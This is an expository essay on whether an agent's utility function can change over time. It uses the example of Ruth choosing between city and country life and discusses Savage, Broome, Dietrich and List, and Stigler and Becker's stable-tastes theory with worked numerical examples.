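# Whether an agent's utility can change over time, or only its plans and beliefs

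## What utility is, and what it would mean for it to change

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and values. Economists also use its models to explain and predict what people do. In the standard version, probabilities represent the agent's beliefs, and a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly the agent prefers some to others. The agent should choose the act whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

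Decision theory has well-developed rules for how people should revise their beliefs, but theorists disagree about whether people also revise their utilities. Some hold that the utility function stays fixed once each outcome is described fully enough, so that an apparent change of values is really a change in information, circumstances or plans. Others hold that a person can come to value the same outcome differently, and that the theory has to model this. The answer affects how economists explain addiction and fashion, and it matters to anyone who must choose now for a later self who may want other things. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and many changes to those numbers reflect no change in the agent, so one first has to know what would count as a change in utility.

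### Acts, states and outcomes

The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known form of the theory in 1954. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it, Savage starts from states and outcomes. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control and may be uncertain about. An outcome, or consequence, is what results from an act in a given state, described in every respect the agent cares about. An act determines which outcome the agent gets in each state.

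The encyclopedia's example is a stroll, with or without an umbrella. Suppose the walker thinks rain has a probability of 0.3 and assigns the outcomes these utilities:

| Act | No rain (0.7) | Rain (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroll without umbrella | Very comfortable stroll: 10 | Miserable wet stroll: 0 | 7 |
| Stroll with umbrella | Comfortable stroll: 6 | Comfortable stroll: 6 | 6 |

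The last column gives the expected utility of each act, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states. In symbols, where *f*(*s*) is the outcome of act *f* in state *s*, the expected utility *U*(*f*) is the sum over all states of *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)). Going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is higher than the 6 for taking it, so the walker leaves it at home.

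Now she hears a forecast and raises the probability of rain to 0.6. The expected utility of going without the umbrella drops to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, while that of taking it is still 6, so she decides to take it after all. The forecast changed the expected utility of an act, but every outcome, including a wet stroll, has the same utility for her as before.

One of Savage's axioms guarantees this separation. It requires that learning which state is actual not change how the agent ranks outcomes. Savage needed this to infer people's beliefs from their bets. If a prize were worth more to someone when it rained, her willingness to bet on rain to win it would no longer show how likely she thought rain was. But the axiom constrains only a single preference ordering, so it leaves open whether the same person will have the same ordering twenty years later.

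### What the numbers mean

According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, doubts about what it means to say that an outcome has utility 5 go back to early twentieth-century economists such as Vilfredo Pareto, who argued that only people's choices could give utility judgements a secure footing. If choices reveal only how a person ranks outcomes, any numbers that preserve the ranking will serve, and their averages can't be used to compare gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which an even chance of utility 2 or 4 averages 3 and beats an even chance of 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order, but the second gamble then averages 5 and wins.

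Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to get more than a ranking from someone's preferences. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the chances until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when Cardiff's chance is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility for her is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 3/4 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

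The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Amsterdam could have had 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok would then have had 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. The second set of numbers comes from the first by the rule *u*′ = 4*u* + 1. This rule is a positive affine transformation, meaning that it multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility, and that this function is unique up to such transformations. The conditions are that she can compare any two lotteries, that her preferences are transitive, that they respond to probabilities without sudden jumps, and that anything two lotteries have in common does not affect which she prefers.

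So if every number in a person's utility function doubles, her utility hasn't changed. She makes the same choices among the same gambles, just as a room gets no warmer when someone reads its temperature in Fahrenheit. Her utility does change if she ranks the outcomes differently, or if the ratios between differences in utility change, which can happen while the ranking stays the same. Suppose the traveller still ranks Cardiff first and Amsterdam last, but Bangkok has fallen from 3/4 of the way up the scale between them to 1/4. Offered Bangkok for certain or a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, she would once have taken Bangkok but now takes the toss.

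### Ruth in the city and the country

The rest of this discussion uses one example. Ruth considers where to live from age 40 on, first when she is 20 and again when she is 40. At 20 she favours the city, but at 40 she moves to the country. Three different explanations fit these facts.

(a) Ruth learns something about country life. At both 20 and 40, she assigns a utility of 8 to living in the country with good work nearby, 2 to living there without it, and 5 to living in the city. At 20 she thinks the probability of good work in the country is only 0.25, so living there has an expected utility of 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5, which is less than the city's 5. By 40 she has found out that the work exists.

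(b) At both 20 and 40, the history Ruth ranks highest is one in which she lives in the city when young and in the country later. At 20 she favours the city as the place to be young in, and a careless listener thinks she wants to live there for good. At 40 she moves to the country, as she had always hoped to.

(c) Ruth comes to value the same lives differently. At 20, she assigns a utility of 10 to living in the city from age 40 on and a utility of 4 to living in the country from age 40 on. At 40, she assigns 3 to the city and 9 to the country. She has learned nothing relevant in between.

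We can tell these stories apart by comparing how Ruth evaluates the same fully described outcome at two times. Here *u*₂₀ is Ruth's utility function at 20 and *u*₄₀ is her utility function at 40. The subscript gives the time of evaluation, not the time of the outcome, which is life from 40 on in both cases. In story (a), the country with good work nearby has a utility of 8 under both functions, and only its probability has changed. In (b), "city in youth, country later" ranks highest under both. In (c), the city has a higher utility than the country under *u*₂₀ and a lower one under *u*₄₀, so Ruth's utility has changed.

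The numbers in (c) differ by more than a change of scale. The only rule of the form "multiply and add" that takes 10 to 3 and 4 to 9 is 13 − *u*, which multiplies by −1, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking. If Ruth at 40 had given the city 100 and the country 99, the figures would look very different but record no change, because with just two outcomes, the numbers convey only their order. We would need a third outcome, such as a small town, to ask whether the gap had narrowed. The drop from 10 to 3 also does not mean that Ruth lost seven units of anything. Comparing the strength of her preferences at 20 with their strength at 40 takes further assumptions, which become pressing when she has to choose for both ages at once.

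People easily mistake the second story for the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes a preference held at one time about what happens at other times from a preference that changes over time. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an everyday example of the first kind: someone likes a glass of wine now and then, but not daily. Whether she wants wine on Thursday depends on whether she had it on Wednesday. Her desire for wine can therefore vary from day to day without any change in how she ranks whole weeks.

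The test is also informative only if the outcome is "fully described", meaning that the description settles everything Ruth cares about. The same book considers a person looking for a flat who would, other things equal, love 200 square metres. She might still be sorry to learn that she is going to rent a flat of that size, since it suggests a high rent or a bad location. How welcome the news is depends on her beliefs about everything it leaves open. "Living in the country" is incomplete in the same way, so if Ruth evaluates it differently at 40, she may just have new beliefs about schools or buses. People disagree about whether the description should also include Ruth's own tastes at 40, and those who think it should will say that even (c) compares two different outcomes.

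Impatience is a less obvious case. On Monday, someone might prefer 10 units of pleasure that day to 11 on Tuesday, but also prefer 11 units on Saturday to 10 on Friday, because both seem far away. When Friday comes, she wants the 10 units at once. By the comparison test, her utility over dated outcomes has changed, because "10 on Friday" and "11 on Saturday" are the same outcomes all week and she has reversed her ranking of them. Her attitude to delay has not changed, since she has always cared most about the present day. If she had discounted each day of delay by the same proportion, her ranking would not have reversed. By Friday, the values of all the outcomes still ahead of her would have grown by the same factor, which is only a change of scale.

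### Fundamental and derived preferences

Suppose a person may keep one of two lottery tickets and does not care which. Then she learns that the left-hand ticket is the winning one, and now she wants that ticket. Her preferences have changed, but nobody would say that her values have, since she preferred winning to losing all along. Her new preference is a derived preference, which she has because of another preference and a belief. A fundamental preference does not depend on other preferences and beliefs in this way. If we keep asking for the reasons behind a preference, we usually reach a fundamental one, as when someone who prefers coffee to tea can only say that she likes it better.

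In Savage's framework, the distinction corresponds to the two kinds of number in the umbrella table. Expected utilities represent preferences among acts, which are derived. The utility function represents preferences among fully described outcomes, which are fundamental because they do not depend on any belief about the state of the world. Ruth's switch in story (a), like the switch between lottery tickets, is a change in a derived preference, whereas in (c) a fundamental preference has changed.

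Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, draw much the same distinction using the words "extrinsic" and "intrinsic". A person who eats fish because she believes that avoiding meat will lower her cholesterol has an extrinsic preference for fish, which she would lose if she stopped believing this. In classical theories, as they describe them, extrinsic preferences change only when beliefs do, and intrinsic preferences do not change at all. They think this is sometimes wrong, and give the example of a smoker. She prefers to smoke at first, but her friends nag her, and she gives up cigarettes because she decides that a peaceful and healthy life matters more. She still craves them, so at this point she has only traded one thing she wants for another. After some months the craving has turned into an aversion, and she would rather not smoke even if nobody minded. Cadilhac and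 colleagues count this last step as a change of intrinsic preference without any change of belief. The smoker is invented and her beliefs stay the same by stipulation, so the case illustrates the distinction but cannot establish that real smokers who quit change in this way.

Information can also play a part in a fundamental change. Someone who hears that a close friend has died may lose all taste for parties. The news contained nothing about parties, and she does not infer from it that they are dull. It affected her as an illness might, whereas the lottery player got her new preference by working out what her old one implied. This is why story (c) says only that Ruth learned nothing *relevant*, meaning no fact that would give her, with her values at 20, a reason to reverse her ranking of the two lives. She will have learned a great deal in twenty years, and some of it may well have caused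 the shift.

### Mental states or summaries of choice

Talk of what Ruth values assumes that the numbers describe something in her. Mentalists accept this assumption, because they take preferences to be states of mind that, together with beliefs, explain what a person chooses. Behaviourists treat a preference as a summary of a pattern in choices and make no claim about the mind behind them. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice. Seventy years later the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that standard economics does not address mental processes. Most philosophers side with the mentalists. Guala, a philosopher of economics, rejects both readings and takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many causal bases.

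The two readings call for different evidence about Ruth. A mentalist can ask her at 20 how she feels about country life at 40, and treat her answer as evidence about her state of mind. A behaviourist needs evidence from her choices. Perhaps at 20 she turned down a cheap option to buy a cottage at 40, and at 40 she paid full price for the same cottage. Those choices fit story (c), but they fit story (a) equally well, since a person who learned of good work in the village would have done the same. Many of the outcomes that matter here also never come up for choice. Nobody at 20 gets to pick between whole lives, for example, though people plainly have views about them.

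The choice between the two readings also matters when two models fit the same choices equally well. Suppose one economist describes Ruth's choices with a utility function that changes, and another describes them with a fixed function and an extra variable for her circumstances. If utility only summarises choices, and the models agree on every choice she makes or would make, the economists don't disagree about any fact and can use whichever model is easier to work with. If utility is a state of mind, at most one of them is right about what happened to Ruth between 20 and 40.

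## The view that utility is fixed because outcomes are fully described

In story (c), Ruth values living in a city after 40 much less when she is 40 than she did at 20. Some theorists would say that she has evaluated two different outcomes. At 20 she pictures city life for someone who loves crowds and late nights, but by 40 she loves quiet, so she is evaluating city life for someone who loves quiet. She can assign these outcomes different utilities without any change in her utility function.

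The same move works for other apparent changes of utility. A utility function has no separate time variable, but if someone's liking for an outcome seems to depend on the date, we can add the date to the description of the outcome. We can do the same if it seems to depend on what happened earlier or on her tastes at the time. Each complete outcome is then a whole history, including dates and the agent's own condition and tastes. This gives us several outcomes with fixed values in place of one outcome whose value seemed to change.

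### From consequences to whole histories

Savage's framework allows an outcome to include a change in the agent's tastes, because he counted anything that may happen to a person as a consequence. Acquiring a love of quiet is one example.

Economists took a similar step with goods in the 1950s. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu modelled an economy in which prices balance supply and demand in every market at once. They treated goods as different if sellers deliver them at different dates or in different states of the world. An umbrella on Tuesday if it rains is one good, and the same umbrella on Wednesday if it is dry is another. A consumer can pay more for the first without changing her mind about umbrellas, because she uses a single ranking of complete plans for what to consume, when and in which circumstances. All trading in the model takes place at the start, so Arrow and Debreu needed only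 that one ranking and did not have to ask whether she would rank the remaining plans the same way twenty years later.

By 1977, Arrow was willing to count a consumer's tastes as goods. The economist and philosopher Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, quotes a passage in which Arrow lists the ability to enjoy wine as a good along with the wine itself. Arrow concludes that everyone should have the same utility function once the list of goods is complete. He was comparing different people, but the same reasoning would give Ruth the same utility function at 20 and at 40.

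Decisions that unfold in stages, such as those in a game of chess, provide another reason for evaluating whole histories. The blog post *Aggregating utility across time* shows the problems with assigning a utility to each stage and adding them up. A long life of eleven barely tolerable stages, each with a utility of 1, gets a higher total than a short, happy life with a single stage of 10, though it is surely not irrational to prefer the short one. Subtracting 2 from every stage's utility should make no difference, but it reverses the ranking, giving the long life −11 and the short one 8. Averaging the stages avoids this reversal, but it ranks a long life in which every stage is −10 above a life with a single stage of −11.

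The post solves this by treating the whole sequence of stages as the outcome. The sequence's utility then measures how strongly the agent prefers it to other sequences, and doesn't have to be derived from the utilities of its parts. This is a good reason to assign utility to whole sequences, but it doesn't show that the assignment is permanent. The post also points out that preferences among sequences can change, and that the preferences that matter for an agent's first choice are the ones she has when she makes it.

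Contributors to online rationality forums have defended the stronger claim that a utility function over world-histories cannot change. One describes a person's true utility function as a timeless fact about her, which an observer outside time could infer from how she would behave in every possible situation. Another suggests that people who seem to acquire new wants are learning details of a function they have always had.

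### Putting Ruth's tastes into the outcome

Suppose that Ruth at 20 thinks people should live where they like living. She loves the city, but if she came to love the country she would want to live there. We can add her tastes at 40 to the outcomes and give each combination a utility:

| Life from age 40 on | With city tastes | With country tastes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 10 | 3 |
| Country | 4 | 9 |

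At 20 she gives a probability of 0.8 to keeping her city tastes and 0.2 to acquiring country ones. Living in the city from 40 on then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6, and living in the country has 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5, so she favours the city. At 40 she finds that she has country tastes. The second column now applies, and she favours the country, which has a utility of 9 against 3 for the city. The utilities in the table are the same at both ages, and only her probability of having country tastes has changed, from 0.2 to 1.

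Dietrich and List's *Where do preferences come from?* (2010) describes this as a two-step strategy. The theorist first divides the outcomes more finely, until the agent's ranking of them can stay fixed. Each original outcome then becomes an uncertain prospect, because it leaves open which finer outcome will occur. The theorist can now explain any change in how the agent ranks the original outcomes as the result of learning. On this account, Ruth's preference for or against living in the country was always derived from her beliefs and her fixed ranking of the finer outcomes.

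This view is natural for many tastes. A child who hates olives but expects to like them as an adult does not disagree with her adult self. If she could order a meal now for her fortieth birthday, she would have good reason to include olives, because at both ages she wants food that she will enjoy when she eats it.

Dietrich and List accept that the strategy explains some changes of preference, but deny that it works in general. One of their reasons is that if all change comes from learning, it must follow the rules of Bayesian learning, and conditioning can never raise a probability from zero. So at 20, Ruth must have given a nonzero probability to every taste she might have at 40, including tastes for things she had never heard of. A defender could say that she reserved some probability for "tastes I haven't thought of". But she would also need a utility for satisfying them, and it is hard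 to see what would determine that number.

Conditioning also cannot restore a possibility that Ruth has ruled out, so if she learns that she likes quiet, she should not later return to liking crowds. Yet people do go back and forth. The theorist can allow for this by treating Ruth's taste on Monday and her taste on Tuesday as separate facts to learn, but this greatly increases the number of outcomes. If she can be in either of two moods each day, thirty days contain 2³⁰ possible sequences of moods, which is more than a billion. She would need a utility for each sequence combined with each place she might live. Dietrich and List find it psychologically implausible that anyone has so many attitudes. The fixed function was supposed to keep the theory simple, but they think it only moves the complexity from the agent's preferences over time to the range of things she must have preferences about.

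This last complaint is strongest if utilities describe states of mind. An economist who uses them only to summarise choices does not claim that Ruth has a billion attitudes, although a summary with a billion entries is still a poor one.

Dietrich and List also argue that the strategy cannot explain some precautions people take against themselves. In their example, a man fighting an alcohol addiction stays out of a bar because he predicts that he will want to drink once inside. If he had one fixed ranking of complete histories, and no chance events could interfere, he could carry out the history he ranked highest and would have no reason to stop himself from changing course. A defender can reply that resisting a drink is unpleasant, and that this unpleasantness is part of the outcome. The man might always rank staying out first, going in and drinking second, and going in and resisting last.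 That ranking explains both why he stays out and why he would drink if he went in. But it also implies that he would not want a friend to come along and keep him from drinking, since he would then get the history he ranks last. If he would welcome the friend now but resent her in the bar, his ranking of the last two histories has reversed.

*A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) adds cases in which learning seems to be the wrong kind of explanation. A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes the rest of his life to charity. Someone with racist preferences loses them after becoming close to a new neighbour. Someone else grows rich and stops caring about poverty, although she remembers every fact about it that she knew when she was poor. Because these people are imagined, a defender of fixed utility can suppose that they did learn something. The businessman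 may have understood for the first time how short his life could be. The rich person's case is harder to describe this way, because she has all her old information and it no longer moves her.

Dietrich and List think a fixed ranking is more promising if it ranks outcomes as the agent perceives them. A person who cannot tell a caffè latte from a flat white is indifferent between them. Once she notices the difference, she may prefer one, though her ranking of drinks as she perceives them has stayed the same. This keeps the ranking fixed but gives up the idea that it ranks complete outcomes, since her preference between the two actual drinks has changed.

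### When Ruth at 20 disagrees with her later self

Suppose instead that Ruth, at 20, does not agree that she should live in the country if she comes to love it. She values living among people who argue about art and politics, and thinks that loving quiet at 40 would be a kind of giving up. She would rather her later self stay in the city and keep arguing, even if she found it tiring. At 40 she does love quiet, and thinks her younger self was wrong about what makes a life good.

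In histories *h* and *k*, Ruth has country tastes at 40. She lives in the city in *h* and in the country in *k*. Both histories are complete, and Ruth knows everything they contain at both ages. Could one utility function *U* represent her rankings of *h* and *k* at both ages?

- At 20 Ruth prefers *h* to *k*, so *U*(*h*) must be greater than *U*(*k*).
- At 40 Ruth prefers *k* to *h*, so *U*(*k*) must be greater than *U*(*h*), which contradicts the first line.

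Adding detail to the description of *h* does not help, because Ruth evaluates the same description at 20 and at 40. Her opinions at both ages are events in her life, so the history already includes them.

The defender could try to show that this kind of disagreement cannot arise. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, whom Broome quotes alongside Arrow, says that if two people's preferences differ, something must cause the difference. He proposes including that cause in the object of their preferences, and thinks the preferences will then be identical. If he is right, then once Ruth's tastes at 40 are part of the outcome, she has to rank the outcomes the same way at both ages.

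Broome replies with his own case. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's characteristics and pay, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's characteristics and pay. He recognises that as a financial adviser he would not value knowledge as he does now, but he prefers the academic life because he does value it now. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference between the same two lives. When he considers a life in which he has other values, he still judges it by the values he has now. In the same way, Ruth at 20 can know all about her country tastes and still judge them by her city values.

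Arrow and Kolm would have a stronger case if the goodness of a life consisted in only one thing, such as happiness. One of Ruth's two lives would then contain more of it, and if she knew the facts and cared only about having a good life, she would prefer that life at any age. Broome suspects that people who expect everyone's preferences to coincide are assuming something like this. He rejects the assumption because he thinks that life contains different sorts of goods and that no objective scale completely ranks amounts of one against amounts of another. The case for a fixed utility function over complete outcomes therefore depends partly on whether more than one sort of good is at stake. It is strong for preferences about olives, where enjoyment is plausibly all that matters, and much weaker for preferences about politics, religion or the choice of a career.

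Broome also explains why it is so easy to think that one function covers everyone. Suppose a person's preferences between comfort *c* and excitement *e* depend on her age *t*. We can write

*U*(*c*, *e*; *t*) = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*.

At 20, comfort has a weight of 0.2 and excitement a weight of 0.8. At 40, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. A single formula covers both ages, and its value rises with age if comfort is greater than excitement. This rise does not mean that the person likes getting older. Dividing the formula by *t*/100 gives log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*, which represents the same preferences between comfort and excitement at each age, yet its value falls with age whenever *e* is greater than 1. Comfort and excitement are objects of preference, while age is a cause of preference. Age determines which ranking the person has, but the formula doesn't represent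 whether she would rather be older or younger. Broome puts a semicolon before *t* to mark this difference, and warns against mistaking it for a comma.

It would be easy to make this mistake with the table of Ruth's utilities. Its first column has the numbers she gave at 20 in story (c), and its second has the numbers she gave at 40. If we had just copied them across, comparisons between the columns would mean nothing, because we could double her utilities at 40 to 6 and 18 without changing her preferences at that age. Before the doubling, the country with country tastes has a lower utility than the city with city tastes, 9 against 10. Afterwards it has a higher one, 18 against 10. The change could even affect what she should do. Suppose she thought at 20 that she had a 0.4 chance of acquiring country tastes. With the original numbers, the city would have the higher expected utility, 7.2 against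 6. With the new ones, the country would, 9.6 against 8.4. To fill in the table properly, we need to know how Ruth compares all four lives at a single age. That gives us her utility function at that age, but whether she would compare them in the same way at another age is a separate question.

Broome finds the mistake in a model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari. In Broome's simplified version, a person's utility today is the whisky she drank yesterday multiplied by the whisky she drinks today, plus the bread she eats today. Drinking more whisky yesterday makes today's whisky more valuable to her relative to bread. It also makes the total larger, and Yaari assumed that a larger total was good for her. But dividing the formula by yesterday's whisky gives another function that represents the same preferences today, and drinking more yesterday makes this function's total smaller. The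 formula therefore includes yesterday's whisky without showing how she evaluates it, and she may not care at all how much she drank.

Adding the date of evaluation as a second input to *U* removes the contradiction, but the result is time-indexed utility in another notation. *U*(*h*, 20) is the value of *h* as Ruth judges it at 20, which we have been calling *u*₂₀(*h*), and *U*(*h*, 40) is its value as she judges it at 40, or *u*₄₀(*h*). The two-input function stays fixed even if Ruth's utility changes, just as a complete record of someone's weight over her lifetime stays fixed even though her weight changes.

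### Whether an agent keeps the same function

Every utility function is fixed in the sense that it always assigns the same numbers to the same histories. This is true of Ruth's function at 20 and of her function at 40, but it doesn't follow that she has the same function at both ages.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions apply to the preferences a person has at any one time. They therefore don't rule out a utility function that changes over time, although some forum writers think they do. Ruth can satisfy all four conditions at 20 and again at 40, and the theorem then provides one utility function for each age. To get a single function for her whole life, we would need a further condition requiring her preferences among histories to stay the same, which is the point in dispute. One argument for such a condition is that people who reverse their preferences may make choices that leave them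 worse off by their own standards. This would give Ruth a reason to want stable preferences, but it would not show that she has them.

The idea that people discover an unchanging utility function faces a similar difficulty. Ruth may well have been wrong at 20 about what she would enjoy. But if every later preference counts as a discovery, something about Ruth at 20 must have made it true that she already preferred *k* to *h*, even though everything she said, felt and chose pointed the other way. One contributor to the forum discussion objects that a baby is becoming who it will be, not finding out who it already is. A defender of the idea needs some evidence that Ruth had the preference at 20 besides the fact that she has it at 40.

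An observer outside time would not settle the matter either. She would see Ruth ready to choose *h* over *k* at 20 and *k* over *h* at 40. If she recorded each preference with its date, she would be using time-indexed utility. She could instead say that the histories differ, because Ruth commits to the city at 20 in one and makes the decision at 40 in the other. She could then assign a high utility to city life that results from an early decision and a low utility to city life that results from a late one. She could always redescribe the choices in this way.

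### How finely to divide outcomes

If we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, a fixed utility function can fit anything a person does. If we assign 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to every other, she maximises utility whatever she does. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, makes the same point about observed choices. When someone's behaviour changes, an economist can look for a factor that changed at the same time and add it to the utility function. If none turns up, the economist can assume that an unobservable one changed, and Jacobs cites Stigler and Becker's use of human capital as an example. He concludes that whether preferences are stable is, strictly speaking, a matter of definition.

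The same charge applies to theories on which utility changes. Jacobs notes that the economists Robert Michael and Gary Becker defended stable preferences in 1973 partly because a theory that lets preferences change freely can also explain any behaviour after the fact. So being able to describe behaviour with a fixed utility, or with a changing one, does not show whether utility changes. Each side needs to restrict what it may add to its model.

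Broome proposed a restriction on outcomes in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of a man named Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. His preferences seem circular, which would violate transitivity.

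Maurice can answer that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains, since only the second involves cowardice. He can then rank the outcomes consistently: home after turning down Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home after turning down the mountains. But anyone with circular preferences could make this defence, and if it always succeeded, nobody could violate transitivity.

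Broome answers that we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may count the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes if it is rational to care about cowardice. It would presumably not be enough that the travel agent had mentioned Rome on a Tuesday. Broome did not mean this as a test of whether utility changes, but it gives a sensible result in Ruth's case. It is rational to care whether one's home suits one's tastes, so her tastes at 40 belong in the outcome. It may also be rational to care whether one chose one's home at 40 or had to live with a decision made at 20. But *h* itself is the same whether Ruth considers it at 20 or at 40, so there is no reason to split it into two outcomes.

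Someone who applies the rule must be able to say which preferences are rational, but many decision theorists follow David Hume in thinking that no single preference is irrational by itself. These moderate Humeans ask only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another. Broome argues that their position is unstable, because without a standard for single preferences they cannot say when outcomes differ, and so cannot say when preferences are inconsistent. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the moderate Humeans, arguing that standard decision theory assumes from the start that the description of a decision captures everything relevant to the agent, and does not specify which description is legitimate.

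If the agent's own concerns determine how outcomes are described, Maurice doesn't need a theory of rational preference to tell him that cowardice matters, because he already knows he cares about it. An outside observer still needs evidence of this apart from the three choices that the distinction is supposed to explain. Otherwise the observer could excuse the circle as easily as before. For Ruth, the two approaches give the same result. She can tell us that she cares about her tastes at 40, and we can include them. The descriptions of *h* and *k* can contain everything she cares about at 20 and at 40, and she can still rank them in opposite ways at the two ages.

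## The view that tastes are stable and circumstances change

A fixed utility function can fit anything people do, so a good fit is no reason to think that utility is fixed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued on different grounds that tastes are stable over time and similar among people. They admitted that nobody could prove this directly, and asked economists to judge it by how much it helped them explain.

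The title of Stigler and Becker's "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" means that there is no disputing about tastes. On the usual reading, argument has to stop when it reaches a difference in tastes, so an economist who traces a change in behaviour to a change in tastes leaves the rest to psychologists. Stigler and Becker instead take the maxim to mean that people don't argue about tastes because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will be there next year and are the same for everyone. An economist who assumes this has to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes to explain the change.

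Stigler and Becker preferred explanations based on prices and incomes to ones based on changing tastes, because economists know more about how prices and incomes affect behavior. When something becomes more expensive and nothing else changes, people should buy less of it. If they buy more, that counts against an explanation based on price, but not against one based on changing tastes. The assumption of stable tastes was not new. According to the economics paper *Preference Discovery*, nearly all work in microeconomics implicitly depends on it. Economists usually set aside the cases where it looks false, but Stigler and Becker addressed four of them: addiction, habit, advertising and fashion.

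Stigler and Becker did not claim to explain everything. They listed questions they could not answer, such as why blood banks aren't responsible for the quality of their product, and expected readers to think of a dozen more. A single unexplained case would therefore not refute their view.

### Households that produce what they enjoy

In traditional consumer theory, people get utility from the things they buy. In Stigler and Becker's theory, they get it from "commodities", which households produce for themselves from purchased goods, time and skill. For example, a listener combines a concert ticket, three free hours and a trained ear to produce music appreciation. Music appreciation has no market price because nobody sells it, but it has a shadow price, which is the listener's cost of producing one more unit. Two people with the same income and the same utility function may face different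 shadow prices and so buy different things.

In the household production model, a person's preferences among market goods are derived from which commodities she wants to produce and how well she can produce them with each good. Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, counts household production among the auxiliary assumptions of Becker's approach and reports that economists now widely accept it. They can accept it without accepting stable tastes, since a person's preferences among commodities might change too.

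The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, and he attributed this to a change in the man. In Stigler and Becker's model, the listener's tastes stay the same. An hour of listening produces appreciation and also adds to her skill, which they call consumption capital, so her next hour produces more appreciation. Each unit of appreciation then takes her less time, and she consumes more of it, just as people generally buy more of a good when its price falls.

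Here is a small version with invented numbers. A listener has 10 free hours a week. Each hour of listening produces as many units of appreciation as she has units of skill, and each hour spent on anything else produces one unit of other enjoyment. Her utility is 4√*M* + *Z*, where *M* is appreciation and *Z* is other enjoyment. She chooses the hours that make this as large as possible:

| | Skill | Time per unit of appreciation | Hours of listening | Appreciation (*M*) | Other enjoyment (*Z*) | Utility |
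|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 | 1 hour | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Experienced listener | 2 | ½ hour | 8 | 16 | 2 | 18 |

She listens twice as much as before, although the formula for her utility is the same in both rows. Her hours rise because her demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that it responds more than proportionally to price. Halving the price quadruples the amount she wants. If she had wanted only 6 units at the lower price, she would have needed only 3 hours, and she would have got more out of music in less time than before.

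In Stigler and Becker's model, a music listener knows that listening today will make her better at it tomorrow, so she treats some of her listening as an investment. This is most worthwhile when she is young and has many years to use the skill. Near the end of her life, even keeping the skill up may not be worthwhile.

### Heroin, habit and fashion

For heroin, Stigler and Becker reverse one assumption. The commodity is euphoria, and consuming it reduces the "euphoric capital" with which the user produces more. The same dose therefore yields less euphoria each time, and the shadow price of euphoria rises, so in the model she consumes less of it. But she needs more heroin for each unit of euphoria, so her heroin use can still rise.

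Suppose a heroin user has 10 units of money, a dose costs 1, and her utility is *Z* − 16/*E*, where *E* is euphoria and *Z* is the money she has left for other things. At first each dose produces 4 units of euphoria, so her best choice is to buy 2 doses, which give her 8 units and a utility of 6. Later each dose produces only 1 unit, so her best choice is to buy 4 doses, which give her 4 units and a utility of 2. She now uses twice as much heroin to get half as much euphoria, but her utility function has not changed.

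This result requires the demand for euphoria to be inelastic. In the example, the price of euphoria quadruples, but she only halves her consumption. If she had cut it from 8 units to 1, a single dose would have been enough, and her use of heroin would have fallen. Stigler and Becker say that heroin is addictive because the demand for euphoria is insensitive to price, which reverses the common explanation that addicts are insensitive to price because they are addicted. They also conclude that someone who foresaw all the consequences and still took heroin is better off than if others had prevented her. That conclusion depends on using one utility function for her whole life.

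Stigler and Becker treat habit as another result of investment. When a country develops, young people usually change their ways more than old people do. Stigler and Becker's explanation is that older people have skills that suit the old environment and too few years left to recover an investment in new ones, not that the young are more easily dazzled. In their account, advertising works through knowledge, "whether real or fancied". An advertisement for jewellery persuades buyers that each piece will bring them more prestige, which makes prestige seem cheaper to get from jewellery. This is close to saying that advertising changes beliefs.

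Stigler and Becker suggest that people who follow fashion have a stable taste for social distinction, even though the clothes they want keep changing. A person's distinction is the sum of what her social environment gives her and what she adds by her own efforts. Suppose she has 10 units, 6 from her environment and 4 from her efforts, and a 10 per cent rise in income leads her to want 11. If her environment stays the same, her efforts have to rise from 4 to 5, or by 25 per cent. This would explain why spending on fashion rises so steeply with income. When other people dress better, her environment gives her less distinction, and she has to buy the new clothes to keep the distinction she had.

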